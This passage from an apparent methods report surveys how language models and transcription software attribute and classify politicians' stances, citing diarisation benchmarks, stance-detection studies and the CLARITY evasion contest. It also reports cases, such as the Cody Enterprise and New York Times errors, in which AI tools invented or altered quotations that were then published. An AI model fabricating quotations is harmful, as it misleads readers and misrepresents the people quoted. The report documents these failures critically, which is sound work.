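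The speech still counts as Oliver's because he chose to deliver it, as politicians have long delivered lines by speechwriters. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller defended a newspaper article he had written with AI on the same ground: "My name is on the piece. It's my message" (quoted in Tobitt's *AI in journalism*, 2026). An extraction tool should drop the stray comment about a more flowing version, though, because it doesn't state a policy. Exact wording is also weaker evidence in such a speech. Oliver clearly opposes the bill, but a "must" or a "never" in the text may be the chatbot's choice.

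### Speaker errors in automatic transcripts

Many remarks, such as those in local radio interviews, have no official transcript, so researchers have to transcribe the audio. Transcription software must work out the words and, in a step called diarisation, which voice spoke them. It usually gives the voices labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", which someone has to match to people. If an official appears in fifty recordings, the software also needs to recognise the voice each time.

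In September 2026, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, measured how well eight systems do this. They used 129 office meetings, about 13 hours of speech, involving 12 people who recurred from meeting to meeting. One microphone recorded each meeting from a distance, and people talked over each other for about 30% of the speech. The error rate combines mistakes in the words with mistakes about the speaker:

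error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

The software compares the words credited to each person with what that person said. A correctly heard word under the wrong name can count as two errors, since it is missing from one speaker and added to another. In the first column of results, the software can start afresh with each meeting, while in the second, each person must keep one identity across all meetings.

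| System | Error rate, each meeting separately | Error rate, one identity across all meetings | Identities created for 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-DiCoW | 25.6% | 32.2% | 24 |
| ThyVoice | 35.5% | 34.9% | 14 |
| ElevenLabs | 33.6% | 36.1% | 14–16 |
| PyannoteAI | 39.5% | 44.8% | 75 |
| AssemblyAI | 37.2% | 48.3% | 14 |
| WhisperX | 50.0% | 50.4% | 20 |
| Deepgram | 55.1% | 58.7% | 26 |
| OpenAI | 47.2% | 61.1% | 71 |

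Vispute and colleagues developed ThyVoice at their company, Foyer. It had the lowest average error rate across three sets of recordings, at 47.1% compared with 54.8% for ElevenLabs, but the open research system SE-DiCoW did better on these meetings. The other seven systems all used the same outside service to match voices, so their results reflect that service as well as their own transcription. On recordings of two dinner parties, ElevenLabs had an error rate of 44% when each stretch of audio was treated separately and 74% when each speaker had to keep the same identity across all of them.

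Overlapping speech causes much of the error. To recognise someone later, the software stores a voiceprint, a numerical description of the voice. If two people are talking when it makes the voiceprint, the result describes neither of them. In a test on 20 of the meetings, ThyVoice's error rate was 41% when it built voiceprints from clean speech only and 68% when it included the overlaps.

Speakers are easier to tell apart in hearings than in these meetings, because members usually have their own microphones and speak in turn, and the chair calls on them by name. Error rates for formal hearings are probably much lower than those in the table, which are a better guide to town halls, corridor interviews and panel discussions. Even in a hearing, people talk over each other most during hostile questioning, which is often when a witness or member gives a direct answer.

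If the software splits a senator into six identities, a search for her statements may find only some of them. If it merges her with a colleague, her record gains positions she never took. A researcher can notice an incomplete record more easily than a false one, so it is better to set the software to create a new identity when in doubt and let a person merge any duplicates later.

The wording of a transcript without usable labels still gives clues to who was speaking. Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, tested programs that judge whether two transcripts come from the same person. The programs did about as well on automatic transcripts with 14–32% word errors as on human ones, which is encouraging for old transcripts whose audio is lost. But earlier work by some of the same researchers found that accuracy drops,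 sometimes sharply, when the speakers discuss the same topic. Everyone at a hearing discusses the same topic, so wording alone is a poor way to decide which member was talking.

### Officials credited with words they did not say

In the published cases, people have mostly found false quotations by contacting the person quoted or looking for the original. The first widely reported case involved the governor of Wyoming, Mark Gordon. In 2024 Aaron Pelczar, a new reporter at the *Cody Enterprise*, used AI to write stories that contained invented quotations. Hanson (2024) writes in *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* that the first remarks to seem slightly off to journalists at the rival *Powell Tribune* were from Gordon and a local prosecutor. One of the journalists, CJ Baker, began calling the people quoted.

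Governor Gordon's staff learned of the quotations only when Baker called. His spokesman said that one was entirely fabricated and another partly so, according to an Associated Press report carried by KION. Wyoming Public Media (2024), in *Wyoming journalist resigns after using AI-generated quotes*, counted seven people with made-up quotations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later put the number at six, in at least seven stories. MediaPost's *Wyoming Paper Publishes AI-Based False Quotes* reported that Pelczar resigned and that the *Enterprise*'s editor, Chris Bacon, apologised and wrote that it had been his job to catch the error.

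The *New York Times*, a much larger newspaper, made a similar mistake on 14 April 2026. It quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as telling "turncoats" who had changed parties to resign their seats that night and fight by-elections. The words came from an AI tool that had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, which the reporter had not checked. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* traces the story from print to the correction on 1 May. The article had placed the false quotation in a March speech, and the corrected version quoted a speech from April instead.

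The two versions express different positions. In the real speech, Poilievre said that "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". He was proposing to let voters recall politicians, which would need a change in the law. In the invented quote, he demanded that particular politicians resign at once. A reader who knew only that he disliked party-switching would have found both plausible. The AI tool got his general attitude right but misstated his policy, which is what a position map records.

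Other cases in Tobitt's list show how a summary can become a quotation, though the people misquoted were not officials. Peter Vandermeersch, a former head of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, asked chatbots to summarise reports and then wrote from the summaries. Menno van den Bos, a journalist at the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 blog posts. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from a fellowship. The technology site *Ars Technica* fired a reporter who had tried to extract exact passages from a blog post with an AI tool. When the tool refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase from ChatGPT ended up in his article in quotation marks.

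The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* found a different cause in May 2026. A journalist there had an AI tool summarise expert quotations from an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and invented the quotations. *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs, corrected two further quotations and suspended the journalist. A pipeline can fail in the same way if a web page does not load and the model receives an empty document. The program should stop at that point instead of asking the model for quotations.

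Sometimes the quoted speaker does not exist. EFF found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five people as EFF experts, none of whom had ever worked at EFF or, as far as EFF could tell, existed. This poses little risk to a map of officials if a program checks every name against the official list of members.

Tobitt's list, which runs to September 2026, includes no case in which an AI tool caused one official's real words to be published under another official's name. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they are harder to catch than invented quotations. A search for an invented quotation finds nothing, whereas a search for a misattributed one finds the real words, so it looks genuine at a glance. Baker caught the Wyoming quotations partly because they sounded wrong, but a real remark by one senator will usually sound right coming from a colleague in the same party.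 The colleague may not object either, if he agrees with it.

After its case, *Ars Technica* barred its reporters from using AI tools to generate, extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase or "a characterisation of someone's views". Under that rule the site could not publish a position map made by a language model. The rule makes sense for a reporter on a deadline who has no automatic check. It is stricter than necessary for a project that stores every source and compares each quotation with it, though that comparison does not remove the risk of mischaracterising someone's views, which the rule also addresses.

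### How often AI assistants misquote the news

Individual scandals don't reveal an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct quotations the same tools produced. Two audits by broadcasters come closer to providing one. In research published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them questions about the news, telling them to use BBC articles where possible. Forty-five BBC journalists reviewed 362 answers and found significant problems in 51% of them. They found wrong facts, numbers or dates in 19% of the answers that cited the BBC. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% had altered wording or did not appear in the article.

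A 13% error rate would be very damaging to a map of officials' positions. If an official's entry rests on five quotations and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is altered or invented is about 50% (1 − 0.87⁵). The BBC figure counts a changed verb tense the same as a fabricated sentence, and it doesn't cover real quotations attributed to the wrong person.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a larger audit with the BBC later that year. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. According to Press Gazette, 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, compared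 with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Gemini's poor result came mainly from its sourcing.

The two audits used different questions, languages and reviewers, so the difference between 45% and 51% does not measure progress. The headline rates also cover much more than quotations. An answer that lacks a source link counts as a problem even if it names every speaker correctly. The EBU and BBC toolkit that came with the larger audit is more useful for designing a test, because it lists fabricated and altered quotations as separate failures.

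Both audits tested 2025 consumer chatbots on open questions, which they often answered from several web pages at once. Copying exactly from one transcript is a far easier task for a model. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reported that the EBU said in October 2025 it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis. Newer assistants need that kind of retesting.

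The publisher of a map can have someone draw 100 published quotations at random, open each source, and check the words, the speaker and whose view the words express. If all 100 are right, the true error rate is probably below 3%. This audit takes one person a day or two, and it catches accurate quotations credited to the wrong person, which an exact-match check would miss.

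## Classifying support and opposition

Once a record has the correct words and speaker, a model can classify the stance. The researcher writes a *prompt*, an instruction that contains the statement, the target and a definition of each possible label. The model returns a label such as "support" or "opposition", or a number on a scale, sometimes with reasons.

*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) used a prompt that defined the task in a sentence, supplied a target and a social media post, and required a one-word answer, FAVOR or AGAINST. A model following this prompt cannot answer that a post takes no position. If the target were "Government should approve each AI system before release", the model would have to label Thune's remark about guardrails FAVOR or AGAINST, although he was not talking about approval.

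Most prompts therefore offer a third label, and many classifications depend on how it is defined. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (October 2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 a "neutral" label for texts with no discernible stance, unrelated texts, texts that merely report information, and texts too ambiguous to call. A single label simplifies scoring, but a position map needs to distinguish these cases. An unrelated text means that the search returned the wrong passage, while a person should review an ambiguous one. A map also needs a label for conditional support, such as "I'd back it if small firms were exempt."

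In the same test, the two models received statements in batches. The prompt told them to classify each statement independently and to return one answer per identifier, in the original order. The first instruction reduces the risk that one statement affects the label of the next, and the second lets a program detect a missing or misplaced answer.

### The wording of the target

Rewording the target can reverse the label. Suppose a senator says, "Companies can't follow fifty rulebooks. Congress should write one AI law, and the states should step aside." The correct label is support if the target is a federal AI law, but opposition if the target is state AI laws.

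| Target | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Federal law should override state AI laws | Support |
| States should be free to pass their own AI laws | Opposition |
| Congress should pass a law on AI | Support |
| AI companies should have to test systems before release | None |
| AI regulation | Depends on the reader |

The targets about federal and state law are nearly opposites, so the label flips between them. If a project merged labels from two teams that had worded the target in opposite ways, the senator would appear on both sides. Storing the full target beside every label prevents this. Running both wordings is also an easy check, because a model that finds support for both has misread at least one. Negated targets, such as "Federal law should not override state AI laws", are best avoided, since people and models can easily lose track of what "opposition" to them means.

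A topic such as "AI regulation" doesn't specify which policy is at issue. In *Towards Automated Stance Detection in Congressional Hearings with Large Language Models*, Nikolaidis (2025) accepted a topic only if one could sensibly ask whether a speaker supports or opposes it, which allows "vaccine mandates" but not "pandemic". "AI regulation" passes this test too, but the senator above wants more of it from Congress and less from the states. Nikolaidis cites earlier research on tweets about Covid vaccines that replaced the topic with full statements of the reasons people gave. A simple rule then converted the matches between tweets and statements into a stance on the topic, and F1 rose by almost 12 points.

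A target can also be too broad to separate people who disagree. *Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP* (Haunss and Blessing, 2024) re-examines the German debate that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident. Some participants opposed a "fast" exit from nuclear power because they wanted an "immediate" one. A single target such as "Germany should phase out nuclear power" would have grouped them with supporters of the fast exit. The same can happen with AI bills, where one lawmaker may oppose a reporting requirement because they think it goes too far and another because they want licensing instead.

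Even well-worded targets differ in difficulty. Walker and Angst ran the same models and prompts on their five transport targets. The median weighted F1 was 0.78 for "Air travel should be reduced" and between 0.55 and 0.58 for the other four. They could not establish why and warn against assuming that a result for one target holds for another. So a model that does well on federal override of state laws may do badly on licensing.

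### Examples and reasoning steps

A *zero-shot* prompt defines the task and the labels but gives no worked examples. A *few-shot* prompt adds a handful of labelled examples. A *chain-of-thought* prompt instructs the model to reason step by step before it answers. None of these prompts changes the model.

Nikolaidis compared them in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, using ten hearings of the House Oversight Committee from 2023–2025. Each prompt contained a full transcript, averaging about 30,000 tokens, a list of the speakers, and usually two to six topics. The models had to give every speaker's stance on every topic. The few-shot version added three examples of subtly expressed stances and two of remarks that sounded like stances but were not. The step-by-step version listed the stages of the task and required the model to justify each label with passages from the transcript.

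Nikolaidis tested GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. The table gives their macro-F1 scores.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.637 | 0.723 |
| Few-shot | 0.584 | 0.756 |
| Step-by-step, no examples | 0.689 | 0.731 |
| Step-by-step, with examples | 0.666 | 0.758 |

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt, since o3 scored higher than GPT-4o with all four prompts. Adding examples lowered GPT-4o's score and raised o3's. Nikolaidis suggests that GPT-4o relied too heavily on the five examples, which could not cover all the ways that members hint at a view. Step-by-step instructions helped GPT-4o but made little difference to o3, probably because o3 already worked step by step. With only ten hearings, most of these differences could be due to chance. The only clear improvement came from adding step-by-step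 instructions to GPT-4o's prompt with examples.

Both models made three kinds of error. They missed brief remarks on minor topics in long transcripts and marked the speaker as neutral. They also treated facts as mere reporting when a member was using them to argue. For example, a member who lists the jobs lost under a programme is usually attacking it. Finally, they often missed indirect references to a topic. All three errors make officials who took a position look neutral, so a map with these errors would show too many officials as undecided.

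Some of these errors may come from how the models received the text. The two human annotators labelled one speaking turn at a time and then added up each speaker's labels, while the models read the whole hearing and answered in one step. A model that labelled each turn, with the surrounding turns as context, would probably miss fewer brief remarks.

The thesis is a small study of one committee, and its non-expert annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The annotators also found facts used as arguments ambiguous, so some of the models' errors on these are debatable. Labeling took each annotator about two hours per hearing, or 40 hours in all, which helps explain why so few hearings have labels.

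### Party as a reference label

Researchers can avoid hand labelling by using something they already know about each speaker, such as party. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, did this with 20,442 tweets that members of Congress posted about Joe Biden or Donald Trump between September 2020 and January 2021. The reference score was 1 if the tweet's author and the candidate belonged to the same party, and −1 otherwise. Any tweet by the Democrat Nancy Pelosi that mentioned Biden therefore counted as fully favourable, whatever she wrote.

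GPT-4o scored each tweet's stance towards the candidate. With no examples or extra training, its scores correlated with party at 0.80 for Biden and 0.89 for Trump. The correlations for two programs that add up the emotional value of words were 0.19 for Biden and 0.29 for Trump. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, but correlation doesn't measure the percentage of correct answers. If a model scored every tweet 0.3 too favourably, the correlation would stay the same, but some mildly critical tweets would get positive scores.

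Party is a good stand-in here because members of Congress nearly always praise their own candidate and attack the other one. To check this, the researchers scored 200 of the tweets by hand and found that their scores correlated with party at 0.87. If that figure holds for the rest, scoring every tweet exactly as the researchers did would also give a correlation of only about 0.87 with party. GPT-4o's 0.89 for Trump is therefore about as high as accurate scoring could produce.

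The method cannot show whether a model classifies dissenters' tweets correctly. When a Republican criticises Trump, the reference label is wrong, so a model that classifies the tweet correctly is scored as wrong. A model that identified the author's party from slogans and ignored the argument would score very well.

The problem is much worse for policies that divide parties internally. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans support an AI bill, both parties post equally often, and the reference labels treat every Democrat as a supporter and every Republican as an opponent. A model that classified every post correctly would match only 65% of those labels, while a program that looked up the author's party would match all of them. Thune, Johnson and Trump took three different views of guardrails in September 2026, and labeling by party would have given all three the same label.

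Griswold and colleagues based their main conclusions on tweets by ordinary users, which two people had scored by hand. The two scorers agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores) of 0.85. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with their average. This is better evidence that the model can detect stance, although the tweets were not written by officials and the targets were still two famous politicians. Prompts that asked about a tweet's general sentiment worked poorly, especially when the tweet mentioned both men, so naming the target in the prompt mattered.

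The researchers also tried *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on labelled examples. For each candidate, they used 250 hand-scored tweets, 200 to train on and 50 to check progress. Fine-tuned GPT-4o did best overall, but its lead over few-shot and step-by-step prompts was often within the margin of error.

Training on party labels instead of human scores also improved GPT-4o's scoring of ordinary users' tweets, though by less. Nearly all its scores were close to 1 or −1, because those were the only values in the training labels. A map built from these scores would not distinguish mild from strong support. For most maps, fine-tuning is probably not worth the effort, because each new bill may need its own labelled examples.

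### Policies in the news

Opinions about presidential candidates are easier to identify than opinions about policies, partly because most politicians are clear about whom they want to win. In a University of Bremen working paper, *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, Puschmann and Meyer (2026) tested LLMs on policy stances. Five people labelled 264 paragraphs from German news articles as supportive of, opposed to or neutral toward a national speed limit, compulsory heat pumps in private homes, or climate protest movements. The majority label served as the reference.

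| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 |
| Small classifier trained on labelled examples | 0.62 |
| Small classifier without task-specific training | 0.50 |

The margin of error on 264 paragraphs is about five points either way, so the order of the three language models could easily be chance, but their lead over the smaller programs is too large to be. On the easier task of deciding whether an article was political at all, the trained classifier did as well as the language models, at 0.91. Puschmann and Meyer therefore recommend saving the expensive models for work such as classifying stance, where they perform better.

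They also ran GPT-4o and Claude three times each to test consistency, and the models gave the same label every time to 98% and 99% of texts, respectively. This test covered only whether a text was political. Stance labels could be less consistent because more of the cases are borderline.

The human coders often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62 for the speed limit, 0.57 for the protests and 0.54 for heat pumps. To find out whether a model is as good as one of these coders, a researcher would have to score each coder against the majority of the other four and compare those scores with the model's.

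Walker and Angst tried seven ways of dividing the task into prompts. The best single result came from a sequence that asked whether the paragraph contained any stance, then whether the stance concerned the target, and then which side it took, with the target written into one of the steps. The worst design asked for a summary and a stance in the same step. They still advise using few steps where possible, because some shorter sequences did almost as well.

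The rate at which models mistook supporters for opponents, or the reverse, was at most 14.1% for any combination of model, prompt and target. Models confused having a stance with having none far more often. In one direction, that error rate exceeded 50% in about a fifth of the combinations. Many of these combinations used small models and poor prompts that few people would choose today. Still, the pattern agrees with the Delft result that it is harder for models to tell whether someone has taken a side than which side they took.

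Both German-language studies gave the models single paragraphs. Walker and Angst think the rest of the article would have helped both the models and the annotators. For officials' statements, researchers can avoid this limit by giving the model the full answer and the question that prompted it.

### Who wants what

In *discourse network analysis*, a method political scientists use, each entry records an actor, a claim and whether the actor supports or opposes the claim. The claim serves as the target, and the support or opposition is the stance. In Haunss and Blessing's example, "Angela Merkel calls for a swift shutdown of all nuclear power plants", the actor is Merkel, the claim is "swift nuclear phase-out", and she supports it. Researchers then link actors who take the same side on the same claims, and the resulting network shows coalitions and how they change.

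The original study of the German debate identified 1,299 claims by hand in 398 articles from two newspapers, which Haunss and Blessing estimate took more than 400 hours. They tried to reproduce the study with a pipeline that found relevant articles and the claims in them, identified the actors, sorted the claims into categories, and determined each actor's side. The pipeline used classifiers that compare sentences, not language models that generate text, so its results are a low baseline for what is possible now.

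The pipeline chose the right side for 75.8% of claims. A program that always answered "support" would have been right 78.4% of the time, because 887 of the 1,131 claims tested were supportive. Haunss and Blessing call the pipeline's result very good, but this comparison suggests otherwise. Their classifier recognised only 102 of the 244 opposing claims. Opposition is rare in such data because newspapers mostly report what people want.

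Errors accumulated over the whole pipeline. The F1 score for matching the right actor to the right claim ranged from 0.06 to 0.31 over eight periods of the debate, even without checking whether support and opposition were classified correctly. The scores were low partly because the program linked a claim to an actor only if both appeared in the same sentence, so it missed sentences that referred to the actor as "she" or "the chancellor". The scores are also somewhat too low because the human annotators recorded each pairing only once per article, so finding the same pairing in a different sentence could count as an error.

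A language model can extract the actor and the stance in one reading. Su, Pierrehumbert and Leippold (2026), in *Actors, Frames and Arguments*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash read financial news about climate change. For each actor, the model returned a name, a type such as company or government, a stance (supportive, opposing, neutral or mixed) and a supporting quotation. The researchers compared the output with labels on 2,000 articles, each read by at least five volunteers. Macro-F1 was 0.85 for the type of actor and 0.79 for stance. The volunteers' agreement on stance, measured by alpha, was 0.76, well above the agreement in the German-language studies.

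Knowing who is speaking seems to help a program classify the stance. Su and colleagues also trained an older classifier, which reached 0.72 on stance from the article alone and 0.74 when it also received the correct actors. The design suits maps because each stance comes with a quotation, which allows an exact-match check. The test is less demanding than a map would be, because "climate issues" is a broad target and the 0.85 measures whether the model distinguished a company from a government, not whether it named the right person.

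An extracted claim may not contain a policy at all. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to collect claims and their speakers from British news about migration. One entry attributes to the Labour politician Yvette Cooper the claim that the Conservative government had "failed to get a grip" on Channel crossings. The remark criticizes the government's performance, but she could have made it whether she wanted stricter or looser rules. A map of migration policy should list her stance for that remark as "none".

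Models do worse when they also have to choose the target. Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*, gave models posts from a moderated political forum on Reddit and a list of 138 possible targets. The best model, o3, given worked examples and a short description of each target, reached an F1 of 0.87 for stance but only 0.76 for the target. Its accuracy was 87% for stance and 75% for the target, so if the errors were independent, it would get both right for about 65% of posts.

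People found the choice even harder. Two trained annotators picked the same target for 568 of 1,084 posts, and the same target and stance for only 385. The 200-post test included only posts on which the annotators had agreed, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on a random sample. A map should fix its targets in advance, so the model only has to decide whether a statement addresses each one.

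*Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (Chausson and Ross, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the most open-ended version of the task, with no list of targets. The model read batches of 30 tweets about the 2020 US election or the 2022 football World Cup and wrote down the claims they made. On a sample of 720 tweets, a human annotator judged that the tweets made the claims attributed to them in 88% of cases for the election and 87% for the World Cup. The model found only 56% and 63%, respectively, of the claims that a person had listed, even counting partial matches.

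Most of the false claims were extrapolations. For example, the model extracted "FIFA is corrupt" from a tweet that blamed FIFA, football's governing body, "for enabling situations like this". The model also sometimes took sarcasm literally or attributed quotations to the person who posted them. Similar extrapolation could turn a senator's complaint about an AI company into support for regulating it.

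### Newer models on officials' speeches

The closest test of a 2026 model on officials' positions on a policy uses historical speeches. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify 6,531 parliamentary speeches by their stance on women's suffrage. The model's input included up to five speeches before and after each one, to help it follow references and implied arguments. The researchers compared its labels with human labels on 300 speeches.

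| Label | Speeches | Share found (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 96 | 79% | 0.80 |
| Against | 30 | 70% | 0.75 |
| Both | 13 | 15% | 0.22 |
| Irrelevant | 161 | 94% | 0.90 |

Macro-F1, the plain average of F1 across categories, was 0.67, while the average weighted by category size was 0.82. Much of the gap comes from the "both" category, for speeches that argued both for and against. The model found only 2 of these 13 speeches, and without this category macro-F1 would also be about 0.82. Mixed speeches are rare, but the people who give them are often the ones whose votes are in doubt.

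Models are more reliable at deciding what a speech is about than whether it supports or opposes a policy. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studied speeches on AI and work in 33 parliaments. On 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was relevant, with a kappa of 0.95. On another 190 that the researchers chose for their difficulty, kappa fell to 0.68. The F1 score for identifying which responses to AI a speech discussed was 0.88 on the ordinary speeches and 0.83 on the difficult ones. These results are encouraging for finding parliamentary remarks on AI, but a speech can discuss retraining programmes or a tax on automation without supporting either.

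No published test appears to measure how well the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, classify current officials' stances on specific policies. The policy scores between 0.7 and 0.8 come mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models would probably score higher, as o3 scored higher than GPT-4o, but disagreement among human labellers limits how much scores can improve.

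Anyone building a map therefore has to test the chosen model on their own targets, with enough examples of each label. The suffrage test had only 30 opposing speeches, so the true share that Sonnet 4.6 would find could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%. Measuring a share near 70% to within ten points takes about 80 statements with that label. If only one statement in ten opposes a bill, a random sample would need about 800 statements to include that many. People can label fewer statements if a model first picks out likely opposing statements and a smaller random sample is added to catch those it missed.

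## Hedged, conditional and evasive statements

Politicians avoid taking a clear position more often than most people do. Earlier research on televised interviews, cited in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), found that politicians clearly answered only 39–46% of questions, compared with 70–89% for other interviewees. They may have honest reasons, for example that a bill's text is still changing or that a senator wants a concession before she commits her vote. A labeller has to decide how much of a position a statement expresses, which both models and people find hard.

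### Ways of stopping short of a position

Officials commonly stop short in six ways. The examples here are invented.

| What the official does | Example | What the statement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a condition | "I'd vote for it if the fines were lower." | Conditional support, with the condition |
| Endorses the aim but not the bill | "I share the goal of keeping children safe." | Support for the aim, none on the bill |
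| Praises without committing | "The chairman has done serious work here." | None |
| Reports someone else's view | "Teachers back home tell me they want this." | None, unless she adds her own view |
| Offers to consider it | "We should look at it." | None on the bill, mild support for a hearing or study |
| Refuses to answer | "I won't get ahead of the committee." | None, with a note of the refusal |

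Several kinds of hedged, conditional or evasive statements are coded as the same stance, "none", for different reasons, and the record should include the reason. A refusal shows that someone asked the official the question and that the official chose not to answer on that date. "We should look at it" can be a sincere offer or a polite way to let a bill die, and the words alone rarely show which.

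Statements that endorse an aim but not a specific measure cause the most trouble in AI policy, because hardly anyone opposes the aims. Nearly every lawmaker wants AI systems to be safe, so a model that counts "AI must be safe" as support for a licensing bill will report a majority for licensing that doesn't exist.

### One conditional sentence, three targets

Suppose a senator says, "I could support a federal standard if it leaves state laws alone." The word "if" makes her support conditional, and "could" means she has not promised it even if the condition is met.

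| Target | Support/oppose/neutral scheme | Scheme with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Congress should set a federal standard for AI | Support or neutral, depending on the reader | Conditional support, provided state laws stay in force |
| Federal law should override state AI laws | Opposition | Opposition, inferred from her condition |
| Congress should pass Bill A, which sets a standard and leaves state laws alone | Support | Condition met, but she has not committed herself |

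The label in the second row is an inference. She has said what she could do if a bill spares state laws, but she hasn't addressed a bill that overrides them. Most listeners hear "if" as "only if", which linguists call conditional perfection. They are probably right here, since she had little reason to mention state laws otherwise. The record should still mark the label as inferred, in case she later backs a bill that overrides a few state laws.

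In the first row, the label "neutral" groups her with colleagues who have never thought about the subject, while "support" groups her with people who want the opposite of what she wants. Suppose 60 senators say they could support a federal standard, 30 only if it leaves state laws alone and 30 only if it replaces them. A map that labels them all "support" shows 60 supporters, enough to overcome a filibuster. But no bill can meet both conditions, so none can satisfy more than 30 of them.

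A scheme with conditions avoids this by storing the condition in the official's own words, along with the strength of the commitment ("will", "would", "could") and the date. When a bill appears, a person or a model can check whether it meets each condition. Conditional support recorded this way can still be unreliable. A congressman who would back a tax "if every state agreed to it" has set a condition he knows will fail, so a careful reader would treat him as an opponent.

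Extra categories also give labellers more ways to disagree, and models have trouble with them too, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with mixed speeches on women's suffrage.

### The CLARITY contest

The largest recent comparison of models on evasive answers is CLARITY, a contest in the 2026 edition of SemEval, an annual series in which research teams run their programs on the same language tasks. Its categories come from *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024).

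The data contain 3,756 question-answer pairs from interviews published on the White House website. George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden gave these 287 interviews between 2006 and 2023. Reporters often ask several things at once, so the organisers used ChatGPT to split multi-part questions. Three annotators, supervised by a political science expert, checked the splits against the full transcripts and labelled each pair. To check that the annotators read the transcripts, the organisers included 31 altered pairs that would mislead anyone who read only the extract, and the annotators passed.

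The teams developed their systems on these pairs, but the organisers based the final ranking on 237 new pairs from 43 other interviews, some of them decades older. The 3,756 pairs may not all be independent evidence, because only 2,061 remained after *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) removed duplicates.

Each answer belongs to one of nine types, which are grouped into three clarity levels. The last column of the table gives the F1 scores from *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran and Dinh, 2026) for its best system, Grok-4-Fast with step-by-step reasoning, on 308 of the older pairs.

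| Clarity level | Type | What the speaker does | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | Gives the information requested | 0.73 |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Conveys an answer without stating it | 0.31 |
| Ambivalent | General | Stays on the subject but gives no specifics | 0.32 |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Answers only part of the question | 0.13 |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | 0.30 |
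| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on the subject, then shifts to another point | 0.31 |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Openly refuses to answer | 0.72 |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Says he or she doesn't know | 0.82 |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | 1.00 |

CLARITY has no category for conditional answers. If a reporter asked the senator above whether she supported a federal standard, one annotator could reasonably label her answer "explicit" because she stated her terms plainly, and another "partial" because she didn't say yes or no.

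The contest also measures whether an answer is clear, not which side it takes, as Kawada (2026) points out in *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6*. It counts both "implicit" answers, which reveal a position, and "dodging" answers, which reveal none, as ambivalent. A system that mistakes a dodging answer for an implicit one therefore loses no points on clarity, but a position map would gain a stance that nobody took. Tran and Dinh's system recognised only 19% of the dodging answers, and its most common mistake on the rest was to label them implicit.

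### What the systems scored

Forty-one entries competed to sort answers into the three clarity levels. The best reached a macro-F1 of 0.89, and the median entry in the organisers' published ranking scored 0.75. A program that called every answer ambivalent would have scored about 0.22. On the nine types, the best of 33 entries scored 0.68, the second-best scored 0.61, and the median entry scored about 0.52.

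The entries' standing against the organisers' baseline system depends on the version of the baseline scores. Thomas and colleagues first reported 0.68 for both tasks, and by that figure most entries matched or beat the baseline on clarity. Tran and Dinh cite revised baselines of 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for the types. By the revised figure, only six entries beat the baseline on clarity.

The winning team, TeleAI, had a language model assign one of the nine types and then converted each type to its clarity level. Its system sent doubtful cases back with definitions and examples chosen for the labels most easily confused. Sorting by type first helps because many wrong types still convert to the right clarity level. Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos (2026) used the same approach in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* and found that this was true of 58.5% of their wrong types.

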